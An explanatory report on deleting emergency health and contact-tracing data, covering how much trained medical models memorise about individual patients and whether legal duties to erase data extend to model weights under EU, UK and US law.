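Suppose the Australian department had trained a small model on the uploaded records to estimate distance from Bluetooth signal strength. It could probably have justified this as part of making the app work properly, which the Act allowed. At the end of the programme, the Act required the department to delete "COVID app data", meaning data relating to a person that was either registration data or had been stored on a phone. The model's weights would have been neither. OAIC accepted that aggregated data sets computed from the central store were not app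 data, and that the department therefore had to keep them under the Archives Act, which restricts the destruction of government records. By the same reasoning, the department might have been legally required to keep the model. A model that had memorised somebody's contacts would have been harder to classify, and the Act gave no test for doing so.

Singapore's law was more permissive. Anonymising personal data did not count as using it, and the limits on use and the duty to delete did not apply to anonymised data. When the government introduced the bill, it explained in *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) that researchers could still use such data to study the epidemic. A health agency could therefore have anonymised millions of SafeEntry check-ins, trained a model on them to predict how crowds move, and kept the model after February 2024.

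The bill was contradictory on whether that would have been lawful. Its explanatory statement gave removing identifying details as an example of making data anonymous. But the bill defined personal data to include anything that identifies someone in combination with other information, as a month of check-ins without names easily could.

### Evaluating a programme after deletion

In May 2026 Kenneth Tiong, an opposition MP in Singapore, asked how many cases contact tracers had found with TraceTogether, how many of those they would have missed without it, what the programme had cost, and whether the health ministry would publish an evaluation. *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026), the ministry's reply, put the cost at about S$180 million, most of it for tokens, but did not say whether the ministry would publish an evaluation. The ministry said it no longer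 had the detailed data to answer the other two questions because it had deleted the records when it ended the programme.

The ministry offered an estimate in place of the missing figures. Officials had issued about 600,000 quarantine orders, with TraceTogether "supplementing" conventional methods, and the ministry concluded that this would have had a significant effect on the spread of the disease. The estimate cannot support a conclusion about the app because the reply does not show how many of the orders were due to it. The programme would have cost S$300 per order if all of them were, and S$30,000 per order if one in a hundred were.

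In February 2021 the government reported that TraceTogether and other digital tools had cut the average time for contact tracing from four days to less than a day and a half. This plausibly prevented infections, but without the records nobody can now separate TraceTogether's effect from that of the other tools.

The ministry could have answered Tiong without keeping personal records, using a few counts that staff could have made while the programme was running. For example, in a hypothetical month, contact tracers find 1,000 infected people.

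| How tracers found the infected person | Cases |
|---|---|
| Interviews only | 620 |
| Interviews and TraceTogether | 300 |
| TraceTogether only | 80 |

TraceTogether helped find 380 cases, but only the 80 in the last row would have been missed without it. If the programme cost S$5 million that month, roughly Singapore's average, each additional case found cost S$62,500. The app may also have helped with the 300 cases in the middle row, if it found them a day or two before the interviews did, so the ministry should also have recorded the average number of days saved. None of these figures identifies anyone, and the 2021 law exempted aggregated data from deletion, so the ministry could have kept the whole table and still deleted every individual record.

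Before Australia deleted its COVIDSafe data, it had counted the cases and contacts that the app found. InDaily's *Govt scraps "failed" COVIDSafe app* (2022) reported that the app had identified only two cases and 17 close contacts that manual tracers had not already found, at a cost of more than A$21 million, or over A$1.2 million for each additional contact. Butler called the app a "colossal waste". The previous government had attributed the low numbers to strong manual tracing and little transmission for much of the period. The counts give readers some evidence for weighing the two views.

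Australia also had these figures partly because the Act required a report to parliament every six months on how well the app worked. But according to iTnews' *Govt concedes COVIDSafe app 'rarely used' in overdue report*, the first report was late and covered two reporting periods. It appeared a week after a freedom of information request had forced the health department to release a draft evaluation.

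Once the raw data is deleted, researchers can only use the counts that someone thought to make beforehand. Australia's final report lists 37,677 encounters, defined as contacts within 1.5 metres for at least 15 minutes. In October 2021 the developers changed the app's algorithm to register encounters from one minute, but the report leaves out the resulting data. Only a surviving aggregate table could now show how many shorter encounters the uploads contained. Small counts can also expose people, so the report omits the number of uploads from most states and territories. Outside New South Wales and Victoria, there were only six in total.

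Official inquiries take much longer than deleting data. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) came out on 19 November 2026 and covers the period up to June 2022, more than four years earlier. An evaluation of England's testing programme by EY and Oxford researchers, listed as inquiry evidence in the *Transcript of Module 8 Public Hearing on 15 October 2025* (2025), is dated April 2023, about a year after the period it covered. Australia emptied its central store within seven weeks of the end date. An inquiry that began after that would have had only the statistics officials had already produced.

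Keeping every record would not have answered all of the inquiry's questions either, because some data was never collected. In March 2020 the UK largely stopped community testing because it lacked laboratory capacity. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry found that this left policymakers with limited data on transmission and symptoms while the virus was spreading fast. The inquiry also found that people without good digital access had trouble using the apps. An app's records cover only its users, so evaluators need information about people who never installed it to measure how many it failed to reach.

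## What a trained model keeps of its data

If Singapore's health ministry had trained a model on its TraceTogether records before deleting them, some information from those records would have remained in the model's weights. Researchers can measure, at least roughly, how much of the information a model retains is about particular people. This affects what an authority should do with the model, because a model that can reproduce a patient's history is much like a copy of the patient's file.

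### Recall and general knowledge

A health model is meant to make accurate predictions, so an accurate prediction is not in itself a sign of memorisation. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. If the user tells the model that this patient has a cough and is losing weight, it should suggest tuberculosis, as a doctor would. If the user mentions only high blood pressure and knee pain, which don't suggest tuberculosis, a model that still predicts it may be reproducing information from that patient's record in its training data.

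Most cases are less clear, so researchers compare training patients with held-out patients, whose records they left out of the training data. Suppose a model correctly completes 60 per cent of the events in the training patients' records and 59 per cent in the held-out patients' records. It cannot have memorised anything about the held-out patients, so the 59 per cent must come from general patterns, such as doctors usually prescribing metformin for diabetes. Only the difference of one percentage point is evidence of memorisation. The comparison works only if the two groups are alike, so researchers divide the patients at random before training.

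### How researchers test for memorisation

The most direct test is extraction, in which the tester gives the model the opening of a training record and checks whether it produces the rest. Tonekaboni and colleagues count a record as memorised if the model does this while always choosing the most likely next code. A successful extraction reveals actual medical events, but the tester must already have the opening of the record and can mistake a predictable continuation for a memorised one.

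Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given record was in its training data. It works because models are often slightly more confident about records they trained on. An attacker who already has someone's chest X-ray can submit it to a diagnostic model and see how confident the answer is. The attacker learns only whether the X-ray was in the training data, but this can be sensitive. If developers trained the model only on cancer patients, anyone in the training data has had cancer.

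Membership inference matters much less for a model trained on everyone's data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that membership in a national census reveals nothing, because everyone is known to be in it. Foresight's training data covered most people in England, so membership would reveal little. But WardCast's training data came from an epidemic agency's tests and contact lists, so membership would show that a person had taken a test or met somebody who was infected.

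A model may complete a patient's record correctly from general medical knowledge, without having memorised it. Developers can test for memorisation with canaries, which are random markers planted in the training data. If a coin toss decides whether each patient's record ends in "A" or "B", medical knowledge cannot help the model predict the letter. If the model still does better than chance on training patients, it must have retained something about those individuals.

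Researchers usually report the results of the last two tests as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For membership inference, this is the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen held-out record. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, suppose three training records score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three held-out records score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The training record scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs of a training record and a held-out record, so the AUROC is 6/9, or about 0.67.

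For a canary, the AUROC is the probability that the model's output favours A more strongly for a patient who received an A than for one who received a B.

### The November 2026 audit

No one has published a memorisation test of Foresight, but *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that also predicts the next event in a patient's history. EHR stands for electronic health record, and a foundation model is a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The researchers trained a GPT-style model with 49.5 million weights on the records of 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV, a research dataset from a Boston hospital.

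The researchers tested the model at three checkpoints. The early checkpoint came after 30,000 training steps, when the model had made half of its eventual improvement in predicting held-out records. The second came at 550,000 steps, when it predicted those records best. The late checkpoint came at about 730,000 steps, when the researchers' four-day computing budget ran out.

The extraction test used 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients, each with a record of at least 500 tokens. The model received up to 400 tokens of each record and generated the next 100. Its accuracy rose in both groups when it had more of the record, as a doctor's would. At the best and late checkpoints, with 320 to 400 tokens of context, its token accuracy was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for the training patients, or less than one extra correct token per patient.

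The second test examined whether the model would disclose a sensitive diagnosis. The researchers selected 300 patients with depression from the training data and 300 from the held-out data. They prompted the model with the shortest opening of each record that matched no other patient in the training data, with the depression diagnosis removed, and had it continue each record 20 times. At the best checkpoint, depression appeared in 16.4 per cent of the continuations for training patients and 16.8 per cent for held-out patients. The differences at the other checkpoints were also within the range of chance.

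As a check, the same test was run on patients with no depression diagnosis, and the model still produced that diagnosis in 11 to 12 per cent of continuations. About 12 per cent of patients in the whole dataset have the diagnosis, so most of the "disclosures" were guesses at roughly that rate.

The test for depression had limited power. The short prompts contained little clinical information, and the model could write at most 1,000 new tokens, while about a third of the patients with depression were first diagnosed after the thousandth token of their record. With 300 patients in each group, the test could also have missed an excess of about one percentage point.

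The canary test used a second model trained on the same patients, with a random A or B at the end of each record. The AUROC for predicting the letter rose from 0.512 at the early checkpoint to 0.549 at the best one for training patients, but stayed at about 0.5 for held-out patients. Because the letters were random, the model could not have inferred them from medical knowledge, so it had retained something about its training patients, but only weakly. At the best checkpoint, it gave a probability above 55 per cent to the correct letter for 30,529 training patients and to the wrong letter for 22,311. The probability exceeded 75 per cent for only two patients, once for the correct letter and once for the wrong one.

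A weak result could mean that the model memorised little or that the test was bad at detecting memorisation. To find out which, the researchers deliberately overfitted a model by training it on only 1,000 patients until it had almost memorised their records. This model recovered nearly all of the patients' canaries and, given enough context, could also reconstruct their records almost perfectly.

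| Model and checkpoint | Depression produced, training patients | Depression produced, held-out patients | Canary AUROC, training patients | Canary AUROC, held-out patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 228,508 patients, early | 15.5% | 14.9% | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| 228,508 patients, best | 16.4% | 16.8% | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| 228,508 patients, late | 16.0% | 17.4% | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 patients, overfitted | not tested | not tested | 1.000 | 0.500 |

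The canary results strictly apply only to the model with canaries in its training data. That model performed almost as well as the original on medical predictions, so the original probably memorised to a similar extent. Because nobody can add canaries after training, NHS England would have to use extraction and membership inference to audit the existing Foresight weights. These tests require the training records and a set of held-out patients, so an agency that intends to delete its data should run them first.

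### Other tests on health models

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on EHRMamba2, another model trained on MIMIC-IV. The model was little better than chance at identifying patients with sensitive diagnoses when given only a patient's age, but it did better when given the first 50 codes of the patient's record. For 202 patients, it generated a mental health condition in more than 30 per cent of its continuations of their records, and about 72 per cent of those patients had one.

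Many such predictions are ordinary inference. For example, the model predicted HIV after a laboratory result showing a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. Others are harder to explain. When a prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls whom the emergency department soon discharged, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of its continuations.

To investigate cases like this, the researchers changed the patient's age and kept everything else the same. If a small change in age makes the prediction disappear, the model may have been relying on one person's record. In the two cases they present in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, predictions were similar for people of similar ages, which suggests the model relied on general patterns. The test is not decisive, because age is medically relevant and can be a good reason for a prediction to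 change.

Models trained on free text can reveal much more. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 to help with diagnosis, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health System. They deliberately left names and dates in the records. After fine-tuning, the model's first suggested diagnosis was correct in 54.8 per cent of test cases, up from 48.6 per cent. The model also reproduced 3,192 identifying details from the training records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

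Removing identifiers beforehand would have prevented many of these disclosures but not all. When the researchers read 200 of the outputs that resembled the original notes, they found 30 identifying details that the automatic detection software had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive passages, such as histories of substance use or details about relatives.

Li and colleagues also measured how often the model reproduced runs of 30 consecutive tokens from the training notes. The rate was 2.3 per cent with a prompt of 50 tokens and 28.2 per cent with 500. Before fine-tuning, the rates were zero and 7.2 per cent, so even a model that had not trained on the notes could complete some of their standard phrases. In a related model, the rate was rising substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy improved until the seventh. Developers who stop training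 when accuracy peaks will therefore still get some memorisation.

Foresight should be less prone to this kind of leak because its vocabulary of medical codes has no names or sentences. Adding clinicians' notes, as Dobson suggested in 2025, would bring it closer to the Yale case. Unit 8200's planned model of intercepted conversations would be closer still, since people mention names, addresses and family matters when they talk.

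Further training does not reliably remove what a model has memorised. Li and colleagues compared a medical language model before and after developers fine-tuned it for exam questions. Up to 87 per cent of the clinical guideline passages that either version could reproduce were common to both. The hospital that adapted WardCast for its children's wards should not assume that its version has lost the original patients' data.

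### How much a model can hold

A model's size limits how much it can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorisation.

Researchers have measured, in bits, how much of its training data a model keeps. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In the experiments each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, so specifying a token took 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048). Suppose that after training the model gives the correct token a probability of one half. Specifying that token then takes only one more bit, so the model must already hold the other 10. The researchers added up these savings over the whole dataset, then repeated the experiment with more data until the total stopped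 growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

Applied to Foresight, with its 243 million weights and 57 million people, this gives

243 million × 3.6 ≈ 875 million bits

875 million ÷ 57 million ≈ 15 bits per person

Picking one token from Foresight's vocabulary of 40,000 takes about 15 bits. The average person in the data has about 140 events, which would take over 2,000 bits to specify if they were completely unpredictable. Real medical histories are partly predictable, so they need fewer bits, but even at a tenth of that figure the model could not hold everyone's record.

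The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is uncertain. The models in these experiments had between 100,000 and 20 million weights, and Foresight is at least twelve times larger than the largest of them. Storing each weight with more digits raised the figure to about 3.8. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) used a similar method on small models that had to learn random answers to short inputs, and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. At that rate, Foresight could hold about 3 bits per person. Both estimates are far too low for the model to contain a full copy of its training data.

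The same calculation for the audited models shows how much more room they had:

| Model | Weights | People in the training data | Estimated capacity per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted control | 49.5 million | 1,000 | 178,000 bits |
| Full audited model | 49.5 million | 228,508 | 780 bits |
| Foresight | 243 million | 57 million | 15 bits |

On this measure, the full audited model had about fifty times as much capacity per person as Foresight. This overstates the difference because the records in MIMIC-IV are longer, averaging nearly 1,270 tokens. Per token, the audited model had five or six times as much capacity. If memorisation depended only on capacity, Foresight should have memorised its average patient even more weakly than the audited model did.

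But capacity is only an upper limit. Each canary is one bit, so the canaries in the audit totalled 228,508 bits, about a thousandth of the model's estimated capacity. Even so, the model recovered them only slightly better than chance. Song and Ye found something similar in their small models, some of which had enough capacity to memorise their training examples but learned the general rule first.

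### Unusual patients

An average of 15 bits per person would protect everyone only if the model spread its capacity evenly. If Foresight had instead memorised the full 2,146-bit record of one patient in every thousand, those 57,000 records would take up about 122 million bits, or a seventh of its capacity.

Models tend to memorise unusual records more than common ones. A common history resembles thousands of others, so the model can predict it from shared patterns. A rare one produces larger errors during training, which lead to larger changes in the weights. Morris and colleagues observed this tendency in a model trained on English web text. It had usually memorised the texts with the rarest words most, and seventeen of the twenty most memorised texts contained passages in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. Given a single token, the model could reproduce an entire Japanese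 sequence.

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured the privacy risk separately for each patient. They used seven medical datasets, including X-rays, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so each patient was in the training data of about 100 models and not in the rest. They then compared how confident the two groups of models were about that patient's record.

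They calculated each record's AUROC from the formula

AUROC = Φ((*m*₁ − *m*₀) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₀²))

Here *m*₁ and *s*₁ are the average and standard deviation (the typical spread) of the confidence scores from models that trained on the record, and *m*₀ and *s*₀ are the same for models that did not. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. With a spread of 1 in both groups, the AUROC is 0.53 if training on an ordinary patient's record raises the average score from 1.0 to 1.1, and 0.92 if training on a rare patient's record raises it from 1 to 3.

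An average can hide a few highly exposed patients. If an attack has an AUROC of 0.50 for 990 patients and 0.99 for ten, the average is 0.505, and a developer who reports only this number may conclude that the model is safe. In every dataset, Knolle and colleagues found that attacks on the data as a whole did little better than guessing, but a small group of patients was highly exposed. Some stayed exposed even when the attacker had only basic information about them, such as their age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

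Larger models put more patients at risk. On a set of skin images, the share of patients with an AUROC of 0.95 or more grew from none with the smallest model to about one in ten with a much larger model that worked on more detailed images. This memorisation occurred even though the researchers had taken steps to prevent overfitting. To explain it, they cite a theory that when many cases are rare, a model has to fit some of them individually to make the best predictions about new patients.

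Groups with few records in the data were often over-represented among the most exposed. In the emergency department data, patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared 126 per cent more often among the most exposed one per cent of records than in the data as a whole. For Black patients the figure was 31 per cent, and for cancer patients 18 per cent. Foresight's whole-population data should help minority groups and people with rare diseases, but theirs may also be the details Foresight is most likely to have memorised.

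The researchers tested models that give a diagnosis and have not repeated the study on models that generate records. Repeating it would be expensive because it would mean training hundreds of models. Tonekaboni and colleagues did look at rare records in EHRMamba2, by prompting it with a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data. Two diagnoses, sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, made the model likely to produce a sensitive condition, but they would suggest such a condition to anyone.

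Repetition can also increase memorisation. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a slightly altered copy of a text can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. They studied language models, but linked health data has near-copies too, since a GP and a hospital may both record the same heart attack.

The same weakness affects the tests that developers use to show that synthetic records are safe to share. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) compares the published tests of four well-known programs that generate patient records. All four teams reported a membership inference test, but each test measured something different, so the results are not comparable. Each team also reported a single overall score, which could hide a handful of patients whose records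 the program had memorised.

### Effects on returning patients

Memorisation can affect patients even if nobody attacks the model. Health services often use a model on the same population that supplied its training data. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a patient's old records can shift a model's later predictions about that patient towards their earlier state of health. If a model was trained on a woman's healthy heart recordings and she later has a heart attack, it may give the heart attack a lower probability than it would for a patient with an identical recording who was not in the training data.

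The effect was usually small and rare, and it depended on the type of model. On later emergency department records, the researchers found a significant shift in 2.25 per cent of cases with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and in 0.12 per cent with a neural network. In the heart recordings, some shifts appeared more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. In simulations, models that had trained on a patient's history were more likely to miss a new condition but more accurate when nothing had changed. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and nobody has yet measured the effect in a working hospital.

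If the agency deletes its records but hospitals keep using WardCast, the patients whose data the agency collected are the most likely to get distorted predictions. Once the list of those patients is deleted, doctors cannot find out who they are.

### General patterns

The models in these studies kept general patterns far better than they kept details about individuals. The audited model with canaries had an AUROC of 0.549 for its own training patients' random letters. It had an AUROC of 0.911 for predicting which newly admitted patients would need intensive care, although it had never trained on any of their records.

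These patterns hardly depend on which patients supplied the data. In the study of returning patients, Knolle and colleagues trained each model on a different random half of the people available, and the models were almost equally accurate on new patients. Leaving out one person or several thousand would have made little difference to the models' accuracy.

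## Whether a duty to delete reaches the model

A legal duty to erase covers personal data, so the holder has to delete a model's weights along with the records if the weights are personal data. Otherwise, the holder can keep the model unless a regulator or court has another ground for ordering its destruction, usually that the developers had no right to train it. European regulators have mostly argued about whether weights are personal data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to destroy models without settling that question.

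### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

In September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and what follows if the training was unlawful. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, gives national regulators a framework, but they still judge each model.

In the board's view, a model can never be anonymous if its developers designed it to supply information about people in the training data, such as a voice generator tuned on a person's recordings to imitate them. Foresight and WardCast are of a more common type, designed to make predictions about people outside the training data. The board considers that such a model may still have "absorbed" personal data in its parameters. It is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data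 about the people whose records trained it, or that a user could obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. As with other data, only methods that someone is reasonably likely to use count, and the holder has to document why the model passes.

A good average memorisation score would not be enough, because a few people could still be exposed. If an outsider could realistically get WardCast to reproduce the test results of 40 of the 1.9 million people in its training set, the model would probably fail the board's test, because those 40 results are personal data.

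If a regulator finds that the training broke the law, it can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the use of the data, or order the developer to erase the records it used unlawfully. If erasing only those records is impossible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate. The regulator can weigh the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the volume of data, whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would remedy the breach.

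Retraining helps only if the developer has lawful records left. If 19,000 people should never have been in WardCast's training set, the university could retrain the model on the other 1,881,000 with little difficulty. But if the epidemic regulations never allowed the agency to share any of the records for this purpose, the university would have no lawful records to retrain on. Agencies often collect emergency data under a single legal power, so a defect in that power is likely to affect every record.

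The board also considered what happens when someone goes on using a model after unlawful training.

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The developer uses a model that contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case; an order to delete the data also stops its further use by the developer |
| Another organisation uses a model that contains personal data | That organisation should have checked where the data came from, and whether a court or regulator had found a breach |
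| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not make its use unlawful |

The last row means that an agency could train a model unlawfully and still benefit from it, provided the model revealed nothing about individuals. Regulators may still act against the training itself, but the board's approach mainly serves the privacy aim of unwinding and does little for the capability aim. National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, which the board cites, bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

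The Opinion does not address the most common case for emergency data, in which the training was lawful when it happened and the legal basis ended later. By the board's reasoning, the GDPR's storage limit would apply to a model that contained personal data, so the agency would have to delete or anonymise the model once the emergency purpose had ended. The agency could keep an anonymous model. The board also expressly chose not to cover the GDPR's rules on health and other sensitive data, or its rules on whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. A dispute over a model like Foresight would probably depend on both sets of rules.

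### Whether weights are personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, took the opposite position five months before the Opinion, arguing that large language models do not store personal data at all. A model breaks the name "Mia Müller" into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Its weights record, for example, that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, "effort"). Such a relationship describes the German language and reveals nothing about Mia Müller. The EU's courts have treated car identification numbers, IP addresses and exam answers as personal data, but these point to a particular person or their property, and the Hamburg regulator argues that tokens do not.

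If that is right, storing a language model is not processing personal data, and nobody can demand that a developer erase personal data from the model's weights. People keep their rights over what users type into a chatbot and what it produces. Unlawful training would be the developer's offence alone, and would not affect the right of a company or public authority to use the finished model. The paper cites Denmark's regulator, which in 2023 compared a model to a statistical report.

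The Hamburg regulator knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but doubted that this changed the legal position. A plausible output may match a real person by coincidence, and an attacker needs the training data to rule that out. The 25 million queries in one attack cost only 200 dollars, but that figure excludes the researchers' expertise and the nine terabytes of text they used to check the results. The regulator thought that such attacks might take disproportionate effort and that some might break German criminal law. This matters because EU case law disregards means of identification that are illegal or impractical.

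The argument that tokens are too fragmentary to be personal data is weak, because a computer stores every file as fragments that mean nothing on their own. The EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The Hamburg paper replies that a key can restore all of an encrypted file, whereas nothing can restore all of a model's training set. But a regulator only has to find one person's data. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, suggests that the prompt is the key, and that how likely someone is to use it depends on the application. The argument is even weaker for health models such as Foresight, in which a single token can be a complete diagnosis.

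The argument from effort is better, but it depends on who holds the model. An agency that still has the training records can check any output against them in seconds. Once it deletes the records, it can no longer easily tell a medical history the model memorised from one it made up, and neither can a thief who steals the weights. On the Hamburg view, deleting the records could therefore help take the model outside data protection law. Deletion would not protect a patient from an estranged relative who already knows part of the history and can recognise the rest.

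A September 2025 ruling by the CJEU, the EU's highest court, supports this focus on the holder. The court decided that coded data is not necessarily personal for everyone who receives it, and the EDPB takes the same view in its draft guidelines. By analogy, the same weights could be personal data at the NHS, which has the means to identify patients, and anonymous at a company that has only the model.

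Germany's federal regulator has moved away from the Hamburg position. When it opened a consultation on AI models in July 2025, it stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI 2025). IAPP's *Do LLMs store personal data*, an article on the Hamburg paper from an association of privacy professionals, argues that whether models store such data is the wrong question. The EDPB's test avoids that question by having regulators look at what people could get out of a model. The board's 2026 draft on anonymisation keeps this approach, so Hamburg's view is now in the minority, although the CJEU has not ruled on it.

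### The UK's guidance and call for evidence

The ICO takes a position close to the EDPB's in its guidance on AI and data protection. An organisation that must erase someone's training data does not have to erase models built on that data, unless a model contains the data or somebody could use the model to infer it. Deleting the GP records would therefore not require deleting Foresight unless tests showed that it revealed something about patients, and nobody has published such tests.

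Other ICO guidance is less favourable to NHS England. In its 2025 complaint, medConfidential quotes the regulator's view that anonymising personal data is itself a form of processing, which is the opposite of the approach in Singapore's tracing law. On the ICO's view, the researchers needed a lawful basis to turn pandemic records into a model, however anonymous the result. medConfidential also notes that NHS England's register still labels many datasets "Anonymised - ICO Code Compliant", which refers to a 2012 code written for an earlier Data Protection Act.

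In 2026 the government published a call for evidence, *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies*. medConfidential argued in its reply that officials draw a false line between personal and anonymous data. It quotes the Goldacre Review, a government-commissioned report on health data, on why it is easier to find a particular person in a national dataset. Suppose someone knows three facts about a patient and finds one match in a sample of 5 per cent of the population. There could be 19 more matches outside the sample, so the searcher can be only about 5 per cent sure of having found the patient. If the dataset covers everyone, a single match has to be the patient.

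The same reasoning would apply to a memorised record in a model of the whole population. Anyone who extracted a unique history from Foresight would have less reason to suspect that it belonged to somebody else. medConfidential adds that an AI system that has processed every newspaper could match reported accidents to dated events in health data. In its reply, medConfidential asks for a complete list of the uses of each person's data and a simple way to refuse the optional ones, but does not discuss deleting models. The call for evidence does not change the law, so the ICO's guidance remains the closest thing to a British rule on the question.

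### Model deletion orders in the United States

A model deletion order requires a company to destroy a model built on data it obtained unlawfully. Lawyers also call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders to give up illegal profits. The FTC began issuing these orders in 2019.

| Company and year of order | What the company had done | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collected Facebook data through a personality app, under false pretences | The data and any work product derived from it, including "algorithms or equations" |
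| Everalbum, 2021 | Used photos from a storage app to develop face recognition, and kept photos after users closed their accounts | The photos from closed accounts, face data taken without consent, and models trained on users' photos |
| WW International and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected information from children in a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The children's data and any models or algorithms built with it |
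| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images and any models derived from them, with instructions to outside recipients to do the same |

These orders go further than the EDPB's Opinion because they cover models developed even partly from the data. The FTC did not have to show that anyone could extract a child's weight from Kurbo's algorithms. It treated the model as something the company should never have had, which serves the capability aim directly. But Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid agreed to settle, and Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself, so none of these cases tested in court whether the agency could impose the remedy on a company that resisted.

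The public has little evidence that any of the companies complied. Everalbum and WW had to swear to the FTC in writing, under penalty of perjury, that they had destroyed the models. The agency appears not to have published these statements or inspected the companies' systems. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, told reporters that its newest face recognition model did not use the app's photos, so the order may have required it to destroy only old models. Cambridge Analytica went bankrupt the year before its order. Its case is a reason to doubt written assurances, because Facebook had accepted its certification that the data was gone, and journalists reported in 2018 that copies still existed. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy when it settled and closed its last stores in 2025.

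In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring the location data broker Gravy Analytics to delete its historic location data and the products it had developed from it. That July the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, though that order concerned fake reviews and did not involve deleting a model. The deletion remedy still exists, but it is unclear whether the agency has made any company destroy a trained model since the review began.

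### Europol's uncategorised data

Europol, the EU's police agency, analyses data that national police forces send it. Its rules let it process data only about certain categories of people, such as suspects, victims and witnesses. Sorting a large dataset into these categories can take years, and Europol kept the unsorted data in the meantime.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions and is separate from the EDPB, opened an inquiry into Europol in 2019 and reprimanded the agency in September 2020. Europol made some changes but set no time limit for sorting the data. On 3 January 2022 the EDPS (2022) ordered it to erase any dataset it had held for more than six months without categorising the people in it. The order allowed twelve months for data that Europol already had.

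EU lawmakers amended the Europol regulation before those twelve months were up, and the amended version came into force on 28 June 2022. Its Articles 74a and 74b let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets that they had sent before that date, according to eucrim's *General Court*. The authorisation had to support an ongoing criminal investigation and follow set procedures, according to a press release by CJEU (2023). The order therefore still applied to data that no member state had authorised Europol to process.

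The EDPS went to court, arguing that the new articles retroactively legalised Europol's practice and in effect annulled the regulator's order. The EU's General Court declined to hear the case in September 2023 because the articles did not directly concern the regulator. Riehle's *AG* reports that an advocate general, who advises the higher court, sided with the regulator in May 2025. The CJEU nevertheless rejected the appeal on 17 November 2026. Baldari's *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati* (2026) reports that the judges observed that the EDPS is not a constitutional body and has a limited mandate.

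Alexandersson's critical Swedish commentary, *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* (2026), explains that the court found the regulator had not formally lost any powers. The regulator had complained that a power to order deletion means little if lawmakers can undo the result. The judges did not decide whether the amendment was valid or whether Europol's continued use of the data respected fundamental rights, and both questions are still open almost five years after the order.

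Little is documented about Europol's use of this data in machine learning. Computing's *Europol ordered to delete data concerning individuals with no criminal link* mentioned accusations that the agency was gathering data indiscriminately to create tools and algorithms, but these do not establish that it trained a model on the uncategorised data. The regulator's announcement of the order mentions datasets but not models, so if Europol had trained one, it could apparently have erased every dataset on time and kept the weights. The amended regulation also expressly allowed the agency to use personal data in research projects that train algorithms.

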